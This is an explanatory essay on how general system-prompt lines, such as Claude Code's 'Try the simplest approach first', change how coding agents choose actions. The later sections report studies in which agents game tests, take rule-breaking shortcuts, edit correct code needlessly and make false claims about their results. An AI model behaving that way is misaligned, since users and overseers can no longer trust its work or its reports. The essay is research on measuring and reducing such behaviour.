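# Side effects of general system-prompt instructions on how language models choose actions

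## System prompts and the instructions developers put in them

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model. The model reads it on every request, but most users of the product never see it. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a long system prompt. In spring 2026, users who extracted it from the program found the sentence "Try the simplest approach first without going in circles." The wording comes from their extractions rather than an Anthropic announcement.

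The sentence applies to every Claude Code task, from fixing a typo to migrating a database. Developers write many instructions like it ("be concise", "keep solutions simple"), mostly for sensible reasons, but these can also change how a model solves problems in ways the developers didn't intend. People suspected this sentence early. As complaints about Claude Code's quality increased, a user on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, asked whether a change to the prompt had nudged Claude "into simplistic thinking".

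### What the model reads

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to resend everything the model needs. A typical request carries the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any files or command results from earlier steps. Outsiders can read the system prompt because it ships inside the program, which sends it from the user's own machine with each request. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, described collecting the prompts by downloading each old version of Claude Code, sending it the word "hello", and recording the single request that goes out.

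Claude Code builds its system prompt from separate pieces of text. *Inside Claude Code* (Jamie, 2026) compares the prompt to an operating system, and Piebald (2026), which archives Claude Code's prompts, counted more than 110 pieces. The program adds many of them only under certain settings, and the helper agents it can start have their own prompts.

A user's request concerns one task, but the developer writes the system prompt without knowing what anyone will ask. The system prompt therefore "cannot be as specific", as Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). A file called CLAUDE.md falls between the two. Users keep it in a project's folder and fill it with things an agent should know about that project, such as where the type definitions are. They can edit this file freely, but most will never change the system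 prompt. Instructions from these layers sometimes conflict. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

Training is even less like a system prompt, because it changes the model itself, is expensive, and has effects that last until the next model. A prompt can change with an ordinary software update, and Claude Code is updated often. Piebald's archive covered 157 versions on 17 April 2026 and, by Piebald's later count, 216 on 22 June, an increase of 59 in 66 days. Any of those updates could have changed the prompt, though some may not have.

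### A short session with an agent

Claude Code is an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again.

Suppose a user types that the monthly report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. The program sends the model the system prompt, the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and an input, such as a search of the project for "end_date". The program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything again, including the system prompt. The model then calls a tool to read the file that builds the report, which has "less than" where it should have "less than or equal to". Its next reply edits that comparison, and the one after that runs the project's tests. When the tests pass, the model writes the user a message with no tool call, and the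 loop ends.

"Choosing an action" means only that the model writes one tool call rather than another, or writes none and stops. Here, the model could have looked at the database before editing. If orders are stored with a time of day and the end date means midnight, the one-character fix recovers only the orders placed at exactly midnight, and the report is still wrong. The model could also have searched for the same comparison elsewhere, or written a new test for the last day of the month, since the old tests had passed with the bug in place. Anthropic encourages this kind of extra work in its *best practices*. It recommends exploring and planning before coding, because an agent that goes straight to code may solve the wrong problem. It also recommends asking for test output instead of an assurance that everything works.

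The prompts, tools, memory, settings and loop around a model make up its harness. One setting, reasoning effort, controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. During 2026 Anthropic set the default to "xhigh" for its Opus 4.7 model and "high" for the others. Users can lower it, and an organisation can cap it, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) suggests for people who want less thinking time and faster replies. A developer who wants a quicker agent can therefore lower this setting or write an instruction in the prompt, but it's much easier to tell what the setting does.

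A session's transcript is the record of its messages, actions, results and any visible reasoning. It can help explain why an agent stopped too early, but it may be incomplete. Zechner found in 2025 that the session files Claude Code saved to disk left out the system prompt and the tool definitions, so a reader could follow every action without seeing the instruction that may have prompted it.

To find out whether a prompt works in general, developers run an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, a set of notes on Claude Code's source, reproduces a programmer's comment that rewording an instruction about what to save in memory raised the score on one test case from 0 out of 2 to 3 out of 3. Another comment, beside an instruction to report results honestly, gives a false-claims rate of 29–30% for one model version and 16.7%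 for an earlier one. Anthropic was evidently measuring at least some of its prompt text, though five runs of one test case are too few to show much.

### The text and history of the "simplest approach" line

CodeDocs Vault also has the whole passage around the line, which is headed "Output efficiency". The passage starts with "IMPORTANT" and an order to go straight to the point, followed by the sentence about the simplest approach and then "Do not overdo it. Be extra concise." Nearly everything after that concerns the text a user sees on screen, with instructions to lead with the answer, skip the filler, and report progress at natural milestones. The passage ends with "This does not apply to code or tool calls."

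The sentence is slightly out of place there, because an approach isn't output. The neighbouring lines are about how the agent talks, but "approach" most naturally means how it solves the problem. The exemption at the end doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it comes right after a preference for short sentences, and the word "this" in it may refer only to that preference.

Anthropic gave this version to outside users and a longer one to its own staff. The longer version put the reader's understanding ahead of "how terse you are". Staff also got a separate instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. The word limits and the "simplest approach" line both aim at economy, but they are separate instructions given to different people, so a test of the word limits is not direct evidence about the other line.

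CodeDocs Vault gives no version number, but its line numbers match those in *Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a chapter of an online book about Claude Code v2.1.88. According to the book's *Version Evolution Log*, that version came with a source map, a file that let people recover 4,756 source files, and Anthropic stopped distributing the map from v2.1.89 onwards. On 2 April 2026, roman01la (2026) published a script in *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* that searches for identical wording and rewrites the line.

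There is less evidence from before and after that. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, an early 2026 capture of a session with Sonnet 4.6, doesn't contain the line, although it does contain "Your responses should be short and concise" and "Keep solutions simple and focused." By v2.1.114, released on 17 April, Piebald's list had no "Output efficiency" entry, but it had one named "Communication style", which asks for brief updates and concise summaries.

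The line was in v2.1.88, and its old heading was gone by v2.1.114. The exact releases that added and removed the line are harder to identify. Claude Code assembles its prompt differently for different sessions, so one capture without the line doesn't show that the whole version lacked it. In *claude code changelog*, a second archive, marckrenn warns that the names of prompt files can change between versions while the content stays the same, so a missing heading is weak evidence that the text was removed. In July Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models. Shihipar doesn't mention the "simplest approach" line, but it would be surprising if it had survived that cut.

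### Rules, facts and general instructions

A system prompt like Claude Code's mixes three kinds of line.

Some are specific rules, such as "NEVER update the git config" (git is the program that tracks changes to code) or a hypothetical "never delete files." A rule like this names an action, so anyone with the transcript can check whether the agent obeyed. Many of these rules were probably written after something went wrong. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a review of the prompt, guesses this about a group of rules on amending saved changes. It also fits Shihipar's account that in the early days Anthropic needed to be sure of avoiding worst cases such as deleted files, and accepted that its guidance would sometimes be wrong.

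Other lines give facts about the setting. The early-2026 capture lists the working folder, the operating system and the name of the model, and says that the user can see any text the agent writes outside its tool calls. These lines aren't instructions, but an agent would work badly if it had these facts wrong.

General instructions describe how to work and apply to every task. Examples are "Be extra concise" and "try the simplest approach first". They don't specify an action or a condition that triggers one. In the invented session above, nobody could point to the step at which the agent obeyed or disobeyed the second instruction, because it might bear on the search, the edit, the decision not to look at the database, or the decision to stop.

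The distinction between rules and general instructions is a bit blurry. Anthropic's old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default and to keep any comment to one short line. This has the form of a rule and can be checked, but it applied to nearly all the code Claude wrote. Shihipar concedes that it was wrong in some cases, because very complex code can need a long comment. Anthropic replaced it with a general instruction to write code "that reads like the surrounding code", on the grounds that newer models have better judgement.

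### Why developers write general instructions

Developers ask for brevity partly to save money. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and in an agent session each request resends what the agent has already written. Providers can store the repeated text and charge less for it, but UT Austin's *Token efficiency* tells students that this "does not shrink context", so the model still has to read all of it. Small savings also add up over millions of sessions. A comment beside the staff-only word limits in Claude Code's source cites research in which numeric limits cut output tokens by about 1.2% compared with "be concise", and adds that Anthropic wanted to measure the effect on quality first.

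Saving tokens at one step can make an agent use more at the next. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports tests of a tool that compresses command output, and concludes that tokens per tool call was the wrong thing to minimise. If useful information is lost and the agent has to repeat work, the apparent saving isn't real. GitHub advises judging such a change over the complete task, from the request to the final result.

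Delay is a closely related reason, since a model takes time to write each token. The prompt for Claude Code's codebase exploration helper included a note that it was "meant to be a fast agent". Sometimes outsiders can't easily tell what the motive is. Anthropic at one point removed an instruction to explain non-trivial shell commands before running them, and Zechner guessed that this had more to do with overloaded servers than with what users wanted.

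Developers also write instructions out of irritation. Atomic Object's *Quit Blabbing, Claude Code! Shorter Answers with Output Styles* describes an instruction file written by a developer who was sick of "walls of text." Just before the post came out, Anthropic (2026) released a built-in "Concise" style for the same purpose. Anthropic describes the style as shortening replies while keeping the work as thorough as before, a distinction that the "Output efficiency" passage had left unclear.

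The last reason is over-built code. *Steering Behavior Through Prompts* says language models tend to add small extras, such as error handling for errors that can't happen, comments on code nobody changed, and abstractions with a single use. The chapter attributes this to training data full of articles recommending these habits. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the prompt, not from an experiment. Users already knew about the tendency, and Claude Code's prompt had several lines against it, including "Three similar lines of code is better than a premature abstraction." In v2.1.88, Anthropic's staff got another line that outside users did not: "Minimum complexity means no gold-plating, not skipping the finish line." Somebody at Anthropic seems to have thought an agent could take a call for simplicity as permission to stop early.

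One commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled that older Claude models readily added "abstraction on top of abstraction", and noted that many people still keep "do not over-engineer" in their CLAUDE.md files. The commenter thought the system prompt now pushed Claude too far the other way, at least for some users. That day, the commenter had used the same system prompt on a project where a quick, hacky fix was just right and on another where they wanted Claude to work as hard as it could.

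## What counts as a side effect of an instruction

The programmer who wanted a quick fix on one project and hard work on another had the same system prompt both times. To decide whether a line in that prompt had a side effect, we'd have to know what Claude would have done without the line and what Anthropic wanted it to do, so a definition of a side effect needs to include both.

### The definition

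Take a system prompt P and a line I that a developer might add to it. Let D be a set of tasks, such as fifty bug reports. Let m₁ to mₖ be different measures of what happens on a task, such as the number of words in the final message, the number of files read, or whether the bug is gone. The effect of the line on measure j is

$$E_j = \overline{m}_j(P+I,\ D) - \overline{m}_j(P,\ D)$$

P+I is the prompt with the line in it, and the bar means an average over the tasks in D. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the tools and the reasoning effort. A model can act differently on two runs of the same task, so the developer should run each task several times under each prompt and average over those runs too.

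A side effect of an instruction is an unintended change in any measure other than the one the developer wrote the instruction to change. Side effects can be helpful, as when "be concise" happens to improve an agent's code. If "be concise" makes messages longer, the instruction has backfired, but this isn't a side effect because message length was the target.

Suppose a developer adds "be concise" to shorten a coding agent's messages. Over fifty bug reports, the average final message falls from 180 words to 90, the agent reads four files per task instead of six, and it still fixes 80% of the bugs. The developer wanted the shorter messages, but the drop in file reads is a side effect. It seems harmless here because the fix rate didn't change, but reading fewer files could matter a lot on other tasks. If the developer had also wanted fewer file reads, to save money, the same drop would not be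 a side effect.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with chat models in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They told eight models to adopt one style at a time, such as friendly, professional or expert. A judge model then compared each reply with a reply to the same message under a neutral prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B in everyday conversation, the judge rated the "friendly" reply more professional in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. If the instruction had no effect on professionalism, the figure would be about 50%. Both prompts asked for the same length because length alone can affect the judge's choice.

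Cho and colleagues use a narrower definition of a side effect than the one above. They count a shift only if it goes against what the similarity of the two adjectives would predict. "Friendly" and "professional" are fairly close on a standard numerical measure of word meaning, so if a friendly prompt makes replies less professional, that counts as a side effect. A computer can apply this test without asking anyone what they wanted. But a developer may equally dislike a shift that the similarity does predict, and they acknowledge that their score doesn't establish a conflict with the developer's intent. For system prompts, intent seems like the better criterion, though it's harder to determine.

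### What isn't a side effect

Sometimes the model ignores an instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, with 6,541 code changes that agents made in those projects. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. If a developer adds "write no comments" and still finds comments everywhere, the instruction has failed, and the comments aren't a side effect of it.

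The agent may also have had the habit all along. If it skips the tests after someone adds "keep it simple", it may have skipped them just as often before. The subtraction in the formula accounts for this, but only if somebody runs the tasks without the line.

The same confusion makes models look more obedient than they are. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) identified models' default behaviour by rerunning coding tasks with rules withheld, and used their own judgement where they lacked such evidence. Across 12 models, compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% over all rules, but from 66.1% to 78.6% over rules that went against the models' defaults. Every model scored lower on the second group, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Some of the apparent compliance was therefore what the models would have done anyway.

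A drawback that the developer knew about and accepted isn't a side effect either. For example, Claude Code used to limit each code comment to one short line. Anthropic accepted that such guidance would sometimes be wrong, so it had more or less accepted that Claude would leave some complicated functions with too little explanation. The size of the drawback matters, though. If a developer accepts a loss of one percentage point in bugs fixed and the loss turns out to be ten, it would be odd to call all ten intended.

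Finally, something else may have changed at the same time as the instruction. If a company adds "be concise" and lowers the default reasoning effort in the same release, comparing that release with the previous one doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin in the system around the model.

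Other lines in the prompt can cause the same problem. roman01la asked Claude Code to port Box2D, a physics engine written in 30,000 lines of C, to JavaScript, with and without the patch to its prompt. The unpatched version wrote 1,419 lines and checked every pair of objects for collisions. The patched version wrote 1,885 lines and used the faster search method from the original engine. The result is suggestive, but each version ran only once. roman01la also ranked the change to the "simplest approach" line among the three that mattered most, which this comparison can't show because it tested all eleven parts of the patch together.

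### A line that misses its target

Suppose a developer adds "double-check your work" so that an agent will fix more bugs. The agent still fixes 70% of the bugs, but each task now costs a fifth more. The instruction didn't have its intended effect, but it had one side effect, the higher cost. A developer who sees no improvement may conclude that the instruction does nothing and leave it in.

Project instruction files can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without these files. Files that the agents had generated raised the cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved. The agents did respond to the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more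 tests and read more files when they had an instruction file.

Some of the extra activity was intended, because many instruction files recommend particular ways of working and the agents followed them. Some developers would also consider more testing worth the expense. The clearest side effect came from GPT-5.1 mini, which issued several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context. This counts as a side effect because developers don't write instruction files to make agents search for them.

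Even the direction of the effect on cost seems to vary. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files were associated with 16.6% lower token use. Both results could be right, since the effect may depend on the tasks and the files' contents.

### A line that helps on some tasks and hurts on others

Suppose a developer adds "keep it simple" to reduce the amount of code an agent writes, and tests it on ten two-line fixes and ten redesigns. The success rate rises from 80% to 90% on the fixes and falls from 60% to 50% on the redesigns. The overall rate stays at 70%, so the average effect on success is zero.

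The line's net effect on the success rate across those twenty tasks is zero, but that figure is useless to someone who mostly does redesigns. If 80% of a company's requests were small fixes, the same line would raise its success rate by 6 points. The developer has to calculate the effect separately for each kind of task.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found a real case of effects that cancel. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". Overall, the two wordings did about equally well, but they differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the most extreme differences, but gaps that large over 100 runs are very unlikely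 to be chance. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why a particular wording helped on a particular question.

It's much easier to see why the effect of "keep it simple" would depend on the task. One Claude Code user wanted the best long-term solution and complained of often having to tell Claude that they didn't want a "quick-n-easy wrong solution" just because it was two lines of code. Other users were still telling Claude not to over-engineer, and the programmer with two projects wanted both. Anthropic similarly advises users to ask directly for a small, clear fix but to plan first when a change spans several files.

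These reactions are anecdotal, and people who are happy with a simple fix rarely post about it. Still, they suggest that one general instruction about simplicity is unlikely to suit everyone. The user complaining about two-line solutions and the user complaining about needless abstractions may both be accurately describing the effects of the same instruction.

### The tasks, the model and the rest of the prompt

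A claim that a line in a system prompt has a side effect is incomplete unless it specifies the set of tasks, the model and the rest of the prompt.

A change in behaviour shows up only in tasks where the behaviour has an opportunity to occur. For this reason, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of request, including broken code and angry customers, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Their paper is about a technique that alters a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, but the point applies to prompts too. Fixing a typo takes no planning, so a test made up of typo fixes can't reveal that a line in a prompt has reduced planning.

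Models differ as well. Cho and colleagues found that, in everyday conversation, "friendly" significantly reduced how professional the replies seemed in six of eight models, so a developer who tested only one of the other two could have missed it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on 17 real tasks and found that the borderline tasks, where an agent could plausibly pass or fail, differed between the two. A line can hardly change the success rate on a task that the agent always passes or always fails, so a set of tasks that works well for testing one agent may be nearly useless for another.

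The rest of the prompt matters because an instruction may repeat something already there. If P says "be extra concise", adding "be concise" will probably change very little, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the instruction is harmless in any prompt. Instructions can also alter one another's effects in less obvious ways, which makes it harder to trace a change in behavior to a single instruction.

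### Recording the intention first

A developer can measure an instruction's effects at any time, as long as the model and the old prompt are still available. The original intention is harder to recover, because people who have seen the results may misremember having intended them.

The wording of the "simplest approach" line leaves it unclear whether Anthropic wanted to change only what users read or also how Claude solved problems. If Anthropic wanted only the first, any loss of care in the code would be a side effect, but if it wanted both, at least some of the reduction in code was the goal. Users can't settle this by testing the line, so they'd need a note from the time about what Anthropic intended.

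Such a note could be short. It would state the measure the instruction should change, any drawbacks the developer accepts and how large they may be, and the tasks and model for the test. It should also give the smallest change that would matter, because almost any edit will change some measure slightly.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) shows why that threshold is useful. It examines revisions to skills, which are reusable instruction files for agents. Before one test, the researchers set a margin of 8 percentage points. In that test, revisions that changed only prose or examples raised compliance with the skill's existing rules by 1.7 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.4). The effect was probably real, but it was too small to count by that margin. If the researchers had chosen the margin afterwards, they could have called the same result either a change or no change.

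Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so a fixed set of measures will miss some. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding unexpected ones. One model reads pairs of replies and proposes differences, and another tests those differences on new replies without being told where each reply came from. In one trial, the two versions of a model differed only in an added instruction to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in every run, even though the questions were about other personas. A persona is much easier to notice than a slight preference for simple solutions, so this doesn't show that the method would catch the subtler effects of a line like "keep it simple". If the method finds a change that the developer's note doesn't mention, it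 is sensible to treat the change as unintended by default.

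## How an instruction changes an agent's choice of action

A language model writes each action one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text it has received, including the system prompt, and the software picks one. A line such as "try the simplest approach first" could therefore make an agent slightly less likely, at every step of a session, to open another file, without any single step looking like a mistake.

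Suppose a bug could involve any of six files, and the agent decides six times whether to check one more. It checks with probability 0.90 without the line and 0.80 with it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it checks all six is

$$0.90^6 \approx 0.53 \ \text{ without the line, and } \ 0.80^6 \approx 0.26 \ \text{ with it.}$$

The chance of a complete check falls from 53% to 26%, while the average number of files checked falls only from 5.4 to 4.8. Someone skimming transcripts would probably not notice that the agent checks slightly fewer files.

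These numbers are invented, and real decisions aren't independent, because the agent's earlier actions are also in the text it reads. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten word games in a row with a rule-breaking shortcut available. Once a model had taken the shortcut, it almost always took it again. If an agent's first decision determined the other five, the chance of checking all six files would fall only from 90% to 80%. If the agent instead stopped searching the first time it decided against a file, the average number of files checked would fall from 4.2 to 3.0.

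### Four possible routes

In the monthly report example, suppose an agent with "try the simplest approach first" in its prompt stops after the one-character fix, without looking at how the database stores dates. If the line caused this, it could have done so in at least four ways:

- It changed what the model takes success to be, so that the agent aimed for a small edit instead of a correct report.
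- It lowered the bar for "good enough", so that the agent still aimed for a correct report but stopped with less evidence that it had one.
- It was advice about messages that spread to the work. The real line sat among instructions to write briefly, and an agent might work briefly too.
- It cut the reasoning in which the model would have compared the one-character fix with the alternatives.

The actions in the transcript would be the same in all four cases, and more than one cause could be involved. Experiments show fairly clearly that wording can change what a model treats as success. The rest is partly conjecture, because researchers have measured some of the steps but not the whole path from a general instruction to a worse action. None of the experiments below used the "simplest approach" line.

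### What the model takes success to be

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent was supposed to leave the code alone, but could edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty. Maintainers often face a similar situation because people report the same bug more than once, or fix a bug and forget to close the report.

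When given only the bug report, the five models changed the code needlessly in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then tried three instructions with two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model changed code that was already correct.

| Instruction with the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
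| Edit the codebase to address the task | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The ordinary instruction "Please edit the codebase" raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits by 24 percentage points. A developer who tested the instruction only on unfixed bugs would have missed this side effect. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 69.0% of those bugs with the instruction and 60.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error, and Sonnet's fix rate hardly changed.

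The instruction "reproduce the bug, then fix it" had a stranger effect. An agent that tries to reproduce a bug by running correct code should discover that there is nothing to fix. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model label Sonnet's transcripts. With the instruction, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 70.0% of sessions, up from 42.5%, and acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 79.5%, up from 68.0%. Yet it edited the code about as often as it did without the instruction.

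When given the option to change nothing, Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 81.0% of sessions, almost the same share as under the other instruction, but its needless edits fell to 19.5%. The choice of instruction mainly affected what the agent did after it recognized the fix. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents refrain from editing only when the instructions present "no change" as a successful outcome. They suspect that agents learn to make needless edits because nearly every training task requires a change. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model differently.

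Their explanation of the prompt is also a bit stronger than the experiment supports. The successful instruction contained a rule for one situation, "don't make changes", and no mention of success, so the agents may just have followed the rule. To separate the two explanations, someone could tell an agent that finding nothing to fix is a good result, without giving it a rule about editing. The experiment does rule out the idea that agents edit correct code only because they haven't checked it. The phrase "then fix the issue" in the weaker instruction may even have discouraged checking, since it implies that there is an issue.

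The agents made somewhat fewer needless edits when they had more evidence that the bug was gone. With no special instruction, Sonnet's rate fell from 35.0% to 27.3% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 39.5% to 30.0% when the project already contained a test for the fixed bug. When the researchers removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software itself, the rates rose to 50.0% and 47.5%. The instruction with the no-change option lowered them to 27.1% and 15.0%.

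However, that instruction seems to have made the agents more willing to do nothing, whether or not that was right. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues applied wrong patches from a weaker model to 150 tasks, so that each bug appeared to have been dealt with but still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the no-change option, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

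All these instructions came in the same message as the bug report, so the effects may differ in size when the instructions are in a system prompt. *SCOPE* (2025) tested identical guidelines in both positions. Its agents made 1,714 errors with no guidelines, 1,461 with them in the system prompt and 1,000 with them in the user's message, but accuracy was highest with the system prompt. *SCOPE* attributes this to agents following the guidelines too strictly when they came in the user's message, and giving up too early. An agent that gives up has fewer chances to make errors, so a low error count can be a result of giving up early.

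### "Don't cheat" and "win at all costs"

Developers sometimes add a line against cheating because agents take unwanted shortcuts that score well. Fewer shortcuts would be the intended effect, not a side effect, but tests of these lines are useful here because they compare how much different wordings change an agent's choices.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports the broadest test, covering eight settings, five of them outside coding. For each setting, the researchers wrote an instruction that named the relevant shortcut and forbade it. The shortcut rate fell in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely took shortcuts to begin with. The rate fell almost to zero in a sales setting but changed much less in the two programming settings. The researchers point out that a real developer won't know every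 possible shortcut in advance, so a real instruction would probably reduce shortcuts less than theirs did.

In a harder test, a rule against shortcuts had only a small effect on average. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build statistical models and get the best score they could on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on new data. A rule against several kinds of invalid shortcut reduced the average rate of shortcut use from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

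Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs with a shortcut, much as Sonnet acknowledged that a bug was gone and edited the code anyway. Prasad and colleagues also had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, but this made almost no difference (56.3% with the judgement, 55.6% without). One possible reason is that the instructions still told the agents to optimise the public score, and the rule only restricted how they could do so.

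Pressure to win barely changed how often models took shortcuts in a study by Roth and colleagues. They tested five models on puzzles at three levels of pressure: a plain instruction to win, a promise of reward and punishment, and a warning that the model would be replaced if it failed. Claude and Gemini took fewer shortcuts under more pressure. Instructions to follow the rules reduced shortcuts in all five models, and explicit bans reduced them further, though not to zero. Each model played only ten games per puzzle at each level, so small effects of pressure could easily have gone unnoticed. "Win at all costs" may also differ from all three levels, because a model can read it as permission to break the rules as well as pressure to win.

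The largest changes came from instructions about what to do when the task can't be done honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. All four versions of the prompt told the agent not to modify the tests. With the two loosest versions, OpenAI's 2025 models GPT-5 and o3 passed this way more than 85% of the time. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to force the code to pass, and the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The four prompts did not significantly affect performance on the normal versions of the tasks.

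The effect was smaller on larger software projects, where replacing the strict wording with a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. But when *ImpossibleBench* let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Giving an agent a way out may not be enough if the prompt doesn't specify when to use it. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compared two prompts that both listed stopping, refusing and asking a human among the agent's options. Only one included an instruction to stop if the tests were logically flawed. The agents behaved differently under the two prompts, but they did not all change in the same way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that an instruction for handling an impossible task strongly reduced shortcuts in models from OpenAI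 and xAI, but had no effect or slightly increased them in the other models.

### A lower bar for "good enough"

Some developers deliberately instruct agents to act on less information. OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 suggests several ways to make an agent search less before it acts. One sample prompt asks for a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct" and allows at most two tool calls in the usual case. OpenAI calls the quoted phrase an "escape hatch" because it lets the model proceed while still uncertain. The guide gives no measurements, but OpenAI evidently expects a short phrase to change when the agent stops searching.

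The instruction "Try the simplest approach first" doesn't mention uncertainty, but it might unintentionally lead an agent to accept a simple fix that passes the tests when it would otherwise have looked for a reason to doubt the fix. This is a guess, and the instruction could also lead an agent to try a simple approach, see it fail and continue, as "first" suggests.

The same guide describes a prompt from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that asked for too much thoroughness. It began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and told the model to get the full picture before replying. This had worked well with older models, which needed the instruction. GPT-5 already gathered a lot of information on its own, and on small tasks the prompt often made it search repeatedly for information it already had. Cursor softened the wording and removed "maximize" from the label around the passage.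 According to OpenAI, GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search and still worked independently.

An instruction that makes an agent more likely to search again can lead to many extra searches, because the agent faces the same choice after each one. If it searches again with probability p each time, the average number of extra searches is p/(1 − p), so raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the average from one to four. Cursor published no such figures, and it changed the label and the wording together, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The case suggests that an unedited instruction can become harmful when the developer switches to a new model.

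Whether a lower bar for acting does harm depends on whether the looking it cuts out was useful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 sessions in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Agents that made their first edit later tended to fix more bugs (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to fix fewer (−0.78). Agents that did more checking also tended to fix more (0.50), although one agent fixed 78% of the bugs with almost no checking.

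In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code was reading less before it edited. Mehtiyev and Assunção's study doesn't show whether an instruction that makes an agent edit sooner will make it fail more, because they only observed the agents and didn't make any of them read more or less. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus edited straight away and fixed 15% of the bugs. Agents built on the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 typically read for about nine steps first and fixed nearly 80%. But Claude Opus 4.5 is a far better programmer, so it would probably have fixed many more bugs than Claude 3 Opus even if both had started editing at once. Each agent also read for about the same time on easy and hard tasks, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when a particular agent reads more or less than usual.

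Comparing the lengths of failed and successful sessions can mislead, because hard tasks produce both long sessions and failures. In the same study, every agent's failed sessions were longer on average than its successful ones. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful sessions were 10% longer. Differences in task difficulty had hidden the advantage of taking more steps.

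The experiment with already-fixed bugs tested one kind of checking more directly. There too, the sessions in which Sonnet correctly left the code alone were more likely to include an attempt to reproduce the bug before any edit (49.2% against 30.0%). But when Gloaguen and colleagues instructed the model to reproduce the bug first, needless edits did not decrease, as the correlation alone would have suggested they would. Reading more before an edit may well help on ordinary bugs, but testing this would require an equivalent experiment that instructs the model to read more first.

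Mehtiyev and Assunção also doubt that prompts matter much for strong models. They compared two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, whose prompts were about 350 and 5,602 characters long. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of bugs fixed was 19.4 percentage points higher in OpenHands. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was only 3.8 points, and the model took a similar number of checking actions per session in each harness (18.2 and 20.0). The harnesses also differ in their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

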